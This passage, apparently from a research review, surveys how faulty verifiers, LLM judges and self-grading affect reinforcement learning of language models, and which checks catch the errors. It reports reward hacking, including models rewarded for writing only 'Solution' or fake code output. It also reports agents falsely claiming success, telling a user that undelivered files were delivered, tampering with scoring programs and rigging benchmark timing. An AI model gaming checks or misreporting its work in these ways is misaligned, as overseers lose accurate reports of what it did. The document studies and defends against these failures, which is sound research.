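On problems where Llama ended up worse or never succeeded, the right answer won about 58% of the votes early in training and almost none by the final third. In between, the winner often changed from one step to the next. Lin and colleagues treat these changes as a warning sign, which they can detect without an answer key. Their method reduces the reward while the winner is changing and gives a little credit to strong runners-up. It also skips many updates on problems where a contested vote has become one-sided. On AIME 2025, Qwen2.5-7B scored 24.1% with this method and 15.6% with plain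 voting, a difference of two or three problems out of 30. The average gain over four benchmarks was 3.2 points.

Wilson and colleagues explain why voting can help despite so many wrong labels. Each update combines many problems, and a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. In the first batch of one training run, 76 problems had a wrong majority. The update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of them, because the other problems in the batch had a much greater effect than each problem's own label.

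Wrong votes cancel out in this way if they push the model in unrelated directions, much as random verifier errors do, but not if they follow a shared rule. The researchers changed about 20% of the correct labels so that long right answers counted as wrong and short wrong answers as right. On a scale where 1 means that the update points in the correct direction and 0 that it is unrelated, the update scored 0.29. With 31% of the labels changed, it scored −0.13, so training pushed the model slightly in the wrong direction.

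Voting is therefore most useful when the majority is usually right and the model's mistakes differ from problem to problem. It entrenches misconceptions that affect many problems, and can entrench an isolated mistake if training keeps returning to the same question. The runs that Wilson and colleagues analysed lasted only about 20 steps, too few to show whether their models would also have collapsed into giving one answer to everything. Even in that time, training on the answer key did better than voting. On MATH-500, it raised the accuracy of the majority answer from 74.7% to 84.5%, while voting raised it to 77.2%.

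Other researchers have made it harder for a wrong answer to win the vote. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also asks the model a rephrased version of each question, and its voting accuracy stayed stable where that of ordinary voting fell sharply. In principle, though, a model that gave the same answer to every question would still win both votes. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when the majority is strong, and uses negative labels to rule out other answers. Of the three, only *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses evidence from outside the model. It checks the answers with a software tool, so a popular wrong answer can lose.

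### A reward for writing "Solution"

A separate language model can also act as the judge. It typically receives the question, a reference answer and the response, and decides whether the response matches the reference. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that used Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The responses of the model being trained suddenly shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the model moved far from its starting version. It was writing only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept marking them correct, so the record gave credit for work that was never done, as it did with the coding agent's invented test log.

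Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges on ten empty responses, including a single colon and a blank space, to questions from five collections. The table gives the share of these responses that the judges accepted.

| Judge | Average | Highest for any response and collection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
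| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Repaired 7B judge | 0.1% | 2.9% |

On primary-school maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the single word "Solution" as a correct answer 90.5% of the time. A model trained with this judge would get more reward by writing that word than by solving the problems, unless it could solve more than about nine in ten of them.

An ordinary test of the judge would not have revealed the fault. On real attempts, Qwen2.5-72B's agreement with human graders was 0.88, almost as high as GPT-4o's 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. Those attempts presumably included few or no empty responses, a gap like the one in the robot detector's calibration set.

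To repair the judge, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions and kept only the first sentence of each, which usually states a plan without carrying it out. They labelled these fragments as wrong and trained a new judge on them along with 160,000 ordinary examples. The new judge rejected nearly all the empty responses, although none of them had appeared in the added examples, and it agreed with human graders as closely as GPT-4o did.

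Simpler fixes had mixed results. Removing the question from the judge's instructions cut Qwen2.5-72B's average error from 87.6% to zero on the primary-school problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions. Asking the judge to reason first and then taking a vote over five verdicts could increase the error. With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, it rose from 12.8% to 87.6% on the primary-school problems.

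These judges are old, and their results are weak evidence about the models developers would use today. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, still relies on the 2025 experiment. It gives error rates of up to 80–90% for a group of models that includes GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 4, but in the original results none of those three exceeded 58%. The survey also describes a test in which three methods for detecting attacks on judges missed between 40% and 100% of the attacks. A developer can check a current judge by submitting a few hundred empty answers before training starts.

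### Finding the right answer among eight

A model that grades itself needs to recognise its good attempts. In *The Self-Verification Cliff* (ICML 2026), Jain tested this ability on 86 AIME problems. Each model wrote eight solutions to a problem and then picked the one it trusted most. AIME answers are whole numbers, so Jain could score the choices exactly.

GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one right answer on 54.7% of the problems but picked a right one on only 41.9%, missing on 11 of the 47 problems it had solved. Its choices were still better than chance, capturing 36% of the possible improvement over a single attempt, which implies that a single attempt was right about 35% of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash captured 43% of the possible improvement. Majority voting did not close the gap between producing and picking right answers, because the answers on these problems were too varied.

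Jain also tried having a different model choose the solution. Compared with self-selection, a stronger model raised the success rate by 3.5 points and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3 points. That is three problems gained and two lost out of 86, which could easily be chance. Jain concludes that the gap widens as models become better at solving problems, but a comparison of two models is weak evidence for a general trend. The missed solutions are stronger evidence that a model can solve a problem without being able to tell which of its solutions is right.

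### Filtering solutions before training

Imperfect judgement can still be useful if the solutions it accepts are better than the ones it rejects. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026), a model wrote several solutions to each question, checked them itself, and then trained on the ones that passed. The process used no answer key, stronger model or software tool. The model checked whether each solution fitted the original question, whether it contained factual or logical errors, and whether its answer was correct. It could repeat each check up to five times, and a solution had to pass every time.

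Such a filter is strict. Five repeats produce 15 verdicts, so even if the model approves a right solution 95% of the time, only about 46% of right solutions pass all 15. A wrong solution that it approves half the time would pass about once in 33,000 tries. These figures assume that the verdicts are independent, but a model with a blind spot may approve the same mistake all 15 times.

Training on the accepted solutions improved Qwen3-4B by 16.7 percentage points on new maths problems, 11.1 on science and 8.3 on coding. The gains were smaller and less consistent for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. In coding, training on unfiltered solutions made the model worse, so the benefit came from the filter. With only a few solutions per question, a strict filter could leave too little to train on.

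This method is less exposed to the feedback that ruined the voting runs. The original model writes and checks all the solutions before training begins, so the new model cannot increase its reward by learning what the checker tends to accept. Repeating the process with the new model as its own checker would bring back some of that risk.

### Checks that are easier than solutions

Self-grading is more reliable when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. He et al. give the example of integration in calculus, where finding a formula can be hard but a computer can quickly test it at a few points. *ReVeal* applies the same idea to programming. Its model writes tests for its own code and runs them, so the results come from the program's actual behavior, although the choice of tests still depends on the model.

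Many proofs and scientific arguments have no such shortcut. A model that makes a plausible mistake may accept it for the same reason. Wu and Raghunathan (2026) studied a process in which one copy of a model writes a solution, another criticises it, and the first tries again (*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*). When the critic was untrained, the scores it gave rose from round to round while accuracy stalled.

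They found that the model located many more mistakes when it saw a correct solution beside the faulty one. They therefore trained the critic to imitate the feedback it gave with the correct solution in view, and rewarded it for correctly judging whether an answer was right. After training, the critic gave feedback without seeing a correct solution. On the hardest science questions, Qwen3-8B got 1.5% right without a critic, 2.1% with an untrained one and 21.0% with the trained one. A model about 30 times larger got 8.0% without a critic.

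Wu and Raghunathan then used the trained critic to help train the model that writes the solutions. Ordinary training on correct answers had stopped helping, but with the critic's feedback, first-attempt accuracy on hard maths problems rose from 36.7% to 47.7%. The reward still depended on the known answer, so a wrong solution earned no reward even if the critic's feedback was favourable.

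## Experiments that corrupt the reward on purpose

In most of the cases so far, the false feedback came from a bug or loophole that someone had to find afterwards. Other researchers start with a verifier they trust, falsify a chosen share of its verdicts, and train a model on the result. Because they keep the true verdicts, they can measure how much the errors harm training. The harm is often small, and these experiments are the main evidence that a learning loop can work despite wrong feedback. However, most of the experiments falsify verdicts at random.

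### When errors only slow learning

Rad and colleagues summarise a verifier with a single number, which statisticians call Youden's index:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

The two rates are the share of correct answers and the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts. A perfect verifier has a J of 1. A coin toss accepts half of each, so its J is 0. If a verifier accepts a larger share of wrong answers than of correct ones, J is negative.

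Let p be the probability that the model answers a particular question wrongly. On average, a correct answer earns J more reward than a wrong one. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, so the gap between their average advantages is J/σ. The update turns this gap into a change in the model's preference for wrong answers, which is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The change is proportional to p(1 − p), because training has nothing to compare unless the model gives both kinds of answer. Converting the preference back into a probability brings in p(1 − p) again, since a probability close to 0 or 1 barely moves when the preference changes. With a learning rate of η, the speed at which p changes is

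dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

Everything here except J is positive, so the sign of J determines which way p moves. If J is above zero, wrong answers die out. If J is zero, p only drifts by chance. If J is below zero, wrong answers take over.

Suppose the model gets a question right half the time. A verifier that misjudges a quarter of correct answers and a quarter of wrong ones has a J of 0.5, and p falls half as fast as it would with a perfect verifier. Training for longer makes up the difference, which Rad and colleagues call "rate, not fate".

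One experiment tested the idea by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. Unit tests checked each program, and some of the verdicts were then flipped at random. The table gives the share of 594 other problems that the model solved on its first attempt, averaged over five runs. Before training, it solved about 12.8%.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
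|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the equation in every row. The model improved even when the verifier rejected 70% of correct programs, but it lost almost all of its ability when J was only slightly below zero. The runs stopped after two passes through the data, when the noisy ones were still behind, so they don't show that every run with a positive J would reach the same score.

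The two rows with a J of 0.3 differ because of σ. When the model fails most problems and the verifier makes only false negatives, nearly all rewards are zero and σ is small, which enlarges the advantages. Under the equation, p falls more than twice as fast at the model's starting level with the false negatives as with the false positives. The equation assumes very large groups, so the difference would be smaller with the groups of eight used here. Rad and colleagues instead cite their formula for the late stage of training, which predicts the opposite because the remaining error shrinks faster when there are no false negatives.

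"Rate, not fate" also depends on how training is set up. Many developers add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting version. Rad and colleagues show that p then settles between 0 and 1, at a point that depends on J, so noise does lower the final score. Some models are also more fragile than the equation suggests. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that flipped all the rewards for a random share of maths questions. With 40% of questions flipped, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when no rewards were flipped. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with only 30% flipped, although J was still 0.4.

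### Twenty-five combinations of errors

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained the model Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with three tests each. A program's reward is the share of tests it passes. In one experiment they combined five false-positive rates with five false-negative rates. The table gives the highest score that each run reached on 90 other exercises, graded without errors.

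| Passing tests recorded as failures | 5% of failures recorded as passes | 15% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.892 | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.887 | 0.878 |
| 15% | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.893 | 0.896 | 0.886 |
| 30% | 0.900 | 0.893 | 0.869 | 0.875 | 0.864 |
| 40% | 0.891 | 0.901 | 0.895 | 0.851 | 0.823 |
| 50% | 0.896 | 0.860 | 0.888 | 0.843 | 0.781 |

The untrained model scored 0.487, and training without errors raised it to a peak of 0.900. With both error rates at 5% the model peaked at 0.892, and with both at 50% it reached 0.781. The run at 50% therefore achieved about 71% of the improvement from error-free training, even though J was zero and the test results carried no information on average.

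Plesner and colleagues never falsified one part of the reward, a penalty of −0.25 for any response without a properly marked block of code. Early in training, many responses ran out of space before they finished, so the model could improve its score a good deal by learning to finish its responses and mark its code properly. The records don't show how much of the improvement came from this and how much from better programming.

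The grid is also limited as evidence about the two kinds of error, because each error applied to a whole group of attempts at once. For each group, the software randomly turned all passes into failures at one rate and, independently, all failures into passes at another. If only one of these happened, every program got the same reward and the model learned nothing from the tests. If both happened, the rewards were reversed. With both rates at 5%, about 90% of groups kept their true rewards and only one in 400 had them reversed. With both at 50%, a quarter kept their true rewards, a quarter had them reversed, and half were uninformative.

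Swapping the two rates leaves these proportions unchanged, so the grid can't show whether false positives do more harm than false negatives. Comparing swapped pairs does give an idea of how much luck affects a single run. With rates of 15% and 50%, the model peaked at 0.886 with one assignment of the rates and 0.860 with the two swapped.

A larger experiment used three to six runs per setting, with a single random decision determining whether a whole group was reversed. Late in training, the average score stayed within one point of the error-free result when up to 20% of groups were reversed and fell by two points at 30%, but the margin of error was wider than one point. Peak scores dropped to 0.817 at 40% and 0.599 at 50%. The score at 50% was far below the 0.781 in the corner of the grid, where only a quarter of groups were reversed.

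Reversing a whole group is a mild form of error because it flips the sign of every advantage. If one group in five is reversed, those groups cancel another fifth, and the remaining three-fifths still point the right way. Errors in individual verdicts can instead place a wrong program above the correct ones in the same group. With an error rate of 10%, reversing whole groups gave a peak of 0.891, while reversing individual attempts gave 0.864 and reversing individual tests gave 0.854.

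Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a problem came up, which they note does not represent a verifier that keeps making the same mistakes. They also tried language models as judges, whose mistakes need not be random. The trained model peaked at 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's scores rose.

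### Rewards from a coin toss

A model can even improve when the reward has nothing to do with its answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards, and its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Random rewards have a J of zero, so the equation predicts no systematic improvement.

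*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO that limits how far one update can change a token's probability, in proportion to its existing value. With a 20% limit, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but one with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Random rewards may therefore strengthen habits the model already has, such as the Qwen maths models' habit of reasoning by writing code without running it. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an account by one of the researchers, reports that training with uninformative rewards raised the share of answers with such code from about 65% to over 90%. Answers with code also tended to be more accurate.

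A second explanation is that the model had seen the test before. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment with newly generated calculations. Correct rewards improved the model steadily, random rewards made training unstable, and reversed rewards quickly ruined the model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to particular layers of the network that retrieve memorised answers. However, it counts any question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as memorised, which partly assumes the conclusion.

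Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. They calculate that clipping carries no useful learning signal under random rewards. Clipping does make the model's output more predictable, but they found that this alone does not improve its answers. They also report gains in Llama and QwQ models, which contamination of the Qwen maths models can't explain. Gupta and Joshi, whose review includes studies in which Llama models improved little or got worse, consider the question open.

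The result weakens some of the evidence that training can withstand bad rewards. If a model would have improved with random rewards, its improvement with a faulty verifier is weak evidence about the verifier. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend including a run with random rewards for comparison. The problem could be widespread, since 44 of the 46 studies in their review that trained a model used a Qwen model.

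### One strategy that always passes

J is an average, and in Rad and colleagues' analysis every kind of wrong answer has the same chance of passing. A strategy that never runs but always logs a success breaks that assumption. The effect can be seen in the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection and from which Rad and colleagues develop their own. If x is a strategy's share of attempts and r its average logged reward, then

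dx/dt = x × (r − average reward of all attempts)

In this illustration, which does not come from their paper, a model answers one question in three ways. Correct answers make up 30% of attempts and pass 90% of the time. Ordinary wrong answers make up 69% and pass 10% of the time. The remaining 1% use an unexecuted strategy and always pass. Together, the two kinds of wrong answers pass 11.3% of the time, so J is 0.9 − 0.113, or about 0.79. By that measure, this verifier is better than the one with a J of 0.7 in the coding experiments.

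| Time (arbitrary units) | Correct | Ordinary wrong | Unexecuted | Logged reward | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 69.0% | 1.0% | 34.9% | 0.79 |
| 5 | 91.2% | 3.8% | 5.0% | 87.4% | 0.29 |
| 10 | 91.6% | 0.1% | 8.3% | 90.8% | −0.09 |
| 20 | 80.2% | 0.0% | 19.8% | 92.0% | −0.10 |
| 34 | 50.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% | 95.0% | −0.10 |
| 60 | 6.9% | 0.0% | 93.1% | 99.3% | −0.10 |

Correct answers at first rise to 93%, at about time 7, as the ordinary mistakes disappear. But a growing share of the remaining wrong answers always pass the verifier, so J falls below zero even though the verifier hasn't changed. The unexecuted strategy then displaces the correct answers. The logged reward rises throughout training. Someone who measured J only before training would have expected the opposite result.

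This doesn't contradict Rad and colleagues' equation, which gives the right direction at each moment if J is up to date. They note that error rates may change during training, but they kept the rates fixed in their experiments.

The speed in this example is less realistic than the direction. In Rad and colleagues' model of basic GRPO, a strategy's growth also depends on how common it already is, so a strategy that starts at 1% takes far longer to become dominant. With a limited number of attempts, it might also disappear by chance before then.

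The outcome also depends on correct answers failing 10% of the time, which gives the unexecuted strategy its advantage in reward. If correct answers always passed, the two would earn the same reward and the ratio between them would stay at 30 to 1. The unexecuted strategy would then settle at about 3% of attempts.

### Test suites that leak by accident

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, examined naturally occurring false positives. The original MBPP tests accept some wrong programs, and the same ones every time. Zhang preregistered the main parts of the study, fixing their criteria for success and failure before the data existed.

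Zhang trained two sets of models on the same 250 exercises. One set received rewards from the original tests, about three per exercise, and the other from an extended collection of about 105 per exercise. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, with five runs of 400 steps for each set of tests. Zhang then used the extended tests to grade both sets of models on 292 other exercises, and repeated the experiment with a DeepSeek model and a Llama model of similar size.

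The leaky tests did little measurable harm overall. Models trained with them logged 8.37 points more reward during training but scored only 0.20 points lower on the other exercises. The true gap was probably no more than 0.75 points, half the limit set in advance. False positives also did not become a larger share of the rewarded programs, even when Zhang trained the other two models for 800 steps. (For the Llama model, the study could easily have missed a modest rise.)

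Some reward did leak to incorrect programs, however. Zhang checked all 2,821 programs from the Qwen runs that had earned a reward and then failed the extended tests. Of these, 47.6% were truly wrong (uncertainty range 36% to 61%). The rest failed for other reasons, such as an extended test that rejected correct code or used invalid input. The share of wrong programs was 68.8% in Zhang's first count and fell as Zhang identified more faulty tests. For the other two models, the share was 45.4% and 62.8%.

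A small number of exercises produced most of the false positives. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and flagged 77 exercises where some programs passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded programs on the flagged exercises were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the unflagged ones. Repairing the 18 worst test suites would have removed about half of the false positives.

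On such exercises, in about 12% of the groups in which at least one program passed, every passing program was a false positive, so all the positive advantage went to programs that had failed the extended tests. Yet the habit of writing such programs did not spread. The untrained models already made the same characteristic mistakes, and Zhang's explanation is that training selected those mistakes and did not teach the model to exploit the tests. On the exercise with the most persistent problem, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, which suggests that the model had not settled on a trick.

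The replicator equation gives a further reason. A correct program normally passes the original tests every time, and so does a wrong program that the tests fail to catch, so the two earn equal rewards. The equation then predicts a steady share of false positives, as in the version of the example where the false strategy levels off at 3%.

These mistakes were also specific to each exercise, unlike an early exit that skips all the tests. Zhang's result is therefore good evidence that ordinary gaps in tests can be harmless for small models over a few hundred steps, but much weaker evidence about a trick that works on every exercise.

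### Random and systematic errors side by side

Egashira and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and varied only the verifier's errors. Some errors were random and others systematic, such as accepting any answer that contained a particular word. The table gives the share of new problems each model solved in one attempt.

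| Verifier's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common maths format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

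Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen's final score by 3.4 points, while accepting every answer that contained the word "python" lowered it by 85. Before training, Qwen had solved 20.6% of the problems, or 53.3% when it chose its words less randomly, so training with the "python" rule removed an ability the model already had.

The models learned to write a short program, followed by an "output" block with an invented number, and to give that number as the answer. In the printed example, the correct result is 79.637 and the invented output is about −33.05. The program never ran, but the verifier rewarded the answer because the response contained the word "python". Writing code without running it may have helped Qwen's maths model on MATH-500, but here it replaced the arithmetic.

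"Certainly" did less damage because the models could put it in front of correct working. Once every answer contained the word, every answer got the same reward and learning stopped. Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with OLMo and 51 three-word phrases to see what makes a trigger dangerous. The result depended mainly on how often the model used the phrase at the start and whether answers containing it tended to be better or worse than average.

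| Phrase that always earned a reward | Share of answers at the start | Answers with the phrase | Final true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | Worse than average | 0.02 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | Better than average | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | Better than average | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | Worse than average | 0.89 |

With "reason step by", the model ended up repeating its instructions over and over. "Let me verify" was less than half as common at the start and disappeared, so the model learned almost as well as with a perfect verifier. This fits the tie in the replicator example, since the verifier also accepted every correct answer and the phrase had no advantage over solving the problem. The equation doesn't explain the collapses, because it treats each question separately. A phrase that earns a reward on every problem is probably easier to learn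 than arithmetic that has to be right each time.

Another experiment supports the example more directly. When "python" earned a reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the word and did almost as well as with a perfect verifier. Correct answers still passed every time, so using the word now earned less than answering correctly.

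The initial error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. In one test, the verifier accepted any answer close enough to the right one, above or below. Egashira and colleagues then made it accept errors on only one side, which halved the range of accepted mistakes. The models, especially OLMo, ended up worse, probably because the rewards now pushed them consistently in one direction.

Systematic false negatives were much less harmful, even in an extreme case where the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo kept using English but added repeated words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Neither model could earn any reward until it avoided the English check, and even then its answer had to be correct.

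A model also has to produce an output that triggers a false positive before it can learn to exploit it. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the fault in the reward did not affect its learning. Whether a model finds a false positive can also vary by chance between runs. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a language model judged answers to maths problems. Five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into giving empty answers that the judge accepted, and the habit was established within about 170 steps.

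## Checks between the result and the update

An acceptance check is a test that a result must pass before a loop may learn from it. The test must establish that the strategy ran, that it had the recorded effect, and that nothing altered the measurement. The evidence must come from a source the fault cannot affect, as with decoupled feedback for the robot in the shower.

### Did the strategy run?

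A language model can write a convincing log of a command that never ran, so proof of a run has to come from the software that runs the commands. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the model requests a tool, and the surrounding software runs it and writes a receipt. The receipt contains the tool's name, the time, and fingerprints of the input and output (short codes that change if the data change). The software signs the receipt with a secret key that the model has no access to. If the model reports a search that has no receipt, the software flags the report as invented.

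Basu tested this on 1,800 scripted agent responses, two-thirds of which contained planted errors. The system caught 94.2% of invented tool calls and 87.6% of wrong counts, such as a report of five emails when the search had found three. Each check took less than 15 milliseconds. Planted errors may be easier to catch than the errors models make on their own, but the coding agent that invented six passing Django tests would have had no receipt for them.

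*Epistemic Guard* (2026) describes a similar system whose receipts also distinguish a call that never started from one that ran and failed. A learning loop needs this distinction because a failed run is evidence against a strategy, while a run that never started is no evidence about it.

A genuine receipt can still mislead. In the example of three strategies, a receipt for C's faulty wrapper would correctly record that the wrapper ran and returned "ok". Only a receipt from the process that runs C itself would reveal the fault. A tool can also run properly and give a wrong answer. Some agents work on systems that issue no receipts, so Basu's software reopens the web pages these agents cite and repeats their calculations. These checks caught 78.4% of invented web addresses.

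### Did it have the effect?

An agent's own report is poor evidence that a task succeeded. In *RUIBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on controlling robots, 82.1% of failed attempts by Anthropic's Claude Code ended with a claim of success, as did 70.9% of those by OpenAI's Codex. In one comparison, telling the agent whenever a single action had failed lowered this rate only from 87.5% to 81.2%. A robot can carry out every movement as instructed and still leave a cup in the wrong place. Three other agents did better in *CodeActionBench* (2026), falsely claiming success in 15.0%, 34.2% and 26.8% of their failed attempts, as judged by a verifier hidden from them.

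The agents in *RUIBench* had often received evidence that their claims were false. A second model, given only the final images the agent had already received, recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's.

An agent that checks its own work can also pick a comparison that the work happens to pass. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 programming tasks that one agent had failed. The agent wrote a final report in 35 of these cases, and each time it stated that it had verified every requirement. In one of them, it held the output of its circuit design at one video frame, moved its own reference model to a different frame, and took the resulting difference of zero as proof of a perfect match.

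*StateAct* (2026), a system for agents that operate computers, uses a separate checker for the final check. The checker has access to the original instruction and the machine, but not to the agent's plan, messages or reasons for stopping. It must find the file or database named in the task on its own, and it rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the agent created. If the work fails the check, the checker sends the agent back to work, up to three times.

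The tools a check uses must also be independent of the agent being checked. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal et al., 2026) describes a task in which an agent must set up a virtual screen with three resolutions. The verifier runs a standard program that lists the available resolutions. An agent could pass by replacing that program with a script that printed the three expected lines.

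Some of what an agent does leaves no trace in the end state. A secure-erase task might require overwriting a file several times before deleting it, but from inside a test container the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two runs in which a tool rejected the same delivery attempt. In one, the agent admitted the failure, and in the other it told the user that it had delivered the files. The agent later made a permitted delivery in both runs, and the verifier gave both full reward. Receipts would help in both cases because they record which commands ran and which calls the tool rejected.

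### Was the measurement untouched?

The scoring program is often in the same folder as the code the agent is editing. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured the effects of two protections on agents that had to improve three machine-learning models, which classified credit risks, images and the sentiment of sentences. One protection calculated the score with a clean copy of the scoring program kept outside the folder. The other stopped the training program from reading the test data.

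A scripted attacker tried both routes in every episode. With only one protection in place, the unprotected route still worked every time, but with both in place, neither route worked.

Ordinary agents, which were not told to cheat, tampered with the scoring in half of the episodes and never read the test data during training. Using the clean copy reduced successful tampering to zero, largely by design, since the edited version no longer determined the score. The rate of one half is weak evidence about intent, because the two language models were small and old and any edit to the scoring program counted as an attempt. Two agent designs also contributed equal numbers of episodes, so a rate of exactly half could mean that one design always made such an edit and the other never did.

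A clean scoring program can still produce a false score. An agent can raise a GPU program's reported speedup by slowing the reference program it is compared with. Zhong and colleagues found an attack that located the reference in memory and made it do useless multiplications before each timed run, for a reported speedup of 93,862x. Comparing the new program's time with the chip's speed limit would not catch this, because that time may be accurate. Running the two programs in separate processes prevents the attack.

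### Holding back a result and undoing what it taught

When a candidate fails a check, a loop that keeps an archive can keep the previous version. A loop that trains weights can leave the attempt out of training, but, as with Composer's broken tool calls, the model may learn to fail in whatever way gets its attempts discarded. It is safer to discard only the attempts that failed because of the infrastructure and to count those that failed because of the model as failures.

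If a check comes late, the system may already have learned from the false result, in which case deleting the original record is not enough. For example, deleting Opus 5's faulty success detector would leave its false labels in place, along with anything the agent had learned from them.

*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) records which memories an agent used to create each new one. When a source turns out to be wrong, the system withdraws everything derived from it, directly or indirectly. It then rebuilds what it can from sound sources, tests the rebuilt versions, and restores only those that pass. Six existing memory systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected memories in use. *MEMOREPAIR* left none, but this follows from its design and requires a complete record, because a memory stays in use if the link to its source is missing.

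On a collection of tool-use tasks, the system restored only 45.1% of the potentially repairable withdrawn memories after corrections and 22.4% after deletions. Trying every possible repair restored only slightly more and used more resources.

The same problem can arise within a single session, because a model's working state still reflects what it has read. In *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026), deleting a record from memory did not change how often the agent later revealed or used the deleted information. The paper proposes returning to a saved point just before the record entered the session and replaying everything after it without the record. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) similarly defines deletion to include every later message derived from the deleted one.

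Few systems can do any of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with persistent memory, found that only 27 offered any way to roll back to an earlier state. None of the works it coded reported how well recovery from corrupted memory worked or what resources it required.

A model's weights contain no record of which results shaped them, so the dependable option is to go back to a copy saved before the first false result and retrain without the false results. This also discards what the model correctly learned after that point, much as Google's data exclusions discard good sales records from the same dates.

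### Tests that the learner writes

Agents that improve their own programs often write the tests too, so people don't have to specify everything in advance. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined how far such tests can be trusted. Seven language models wrote programs to play five Atari games, along with tests for those programs, and revised both over ten rounds. The researchers measured the programs' true scores in games the models could not see.

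In all 35 combinations of model and game, the final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the model's own tests. Yet 15 of the 35 programs played worse than random button presses.

Some models never found a good program, and others found one but lost it in later edits while their own tests kept passing. In one run of the ball game Breakout, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's true score rose to 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while the pass rate on its own tests stayed near 100%.

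Guo and colleagues then added an outside check called SEAL. It runs the old and new programs on a fixed set of hidden games and keeps the old one if the new one does clearly worse. The agent learns only whether the check accepted its revision. The table shows results for four models on Breakout, each with the same number of proposed revisions under every rule.

| Rule for accepting a revision | Average final score | Average fall from the best score reached |
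|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 7.7 | 6.9 |
| The agent's own tests decide | 13.9 | 0.5 |
| Hidden games decide | 15.4 | 0.4 |

Most of the gain came from the option to reject a revision and keep the old program, even when that decision was based on the agent's own tests. The hidden games added only 1.5 points on average in what Guo and colleagues call a pilot. They had a clearer advantage in a larger comparison (15.2 against 7.2 for GPT-5.5, for example), but that comparison did not equalise the number of proposals.

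There is also a theoretical limit on any check that uses only evidence the agent can see. Let α be the share of good revisions that the check rejects and β the share of bad ones that it accepts. Let D measure how different the evidence looks in the two cases, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Guo and colleagues prove that

α + β ≥ 1 − D

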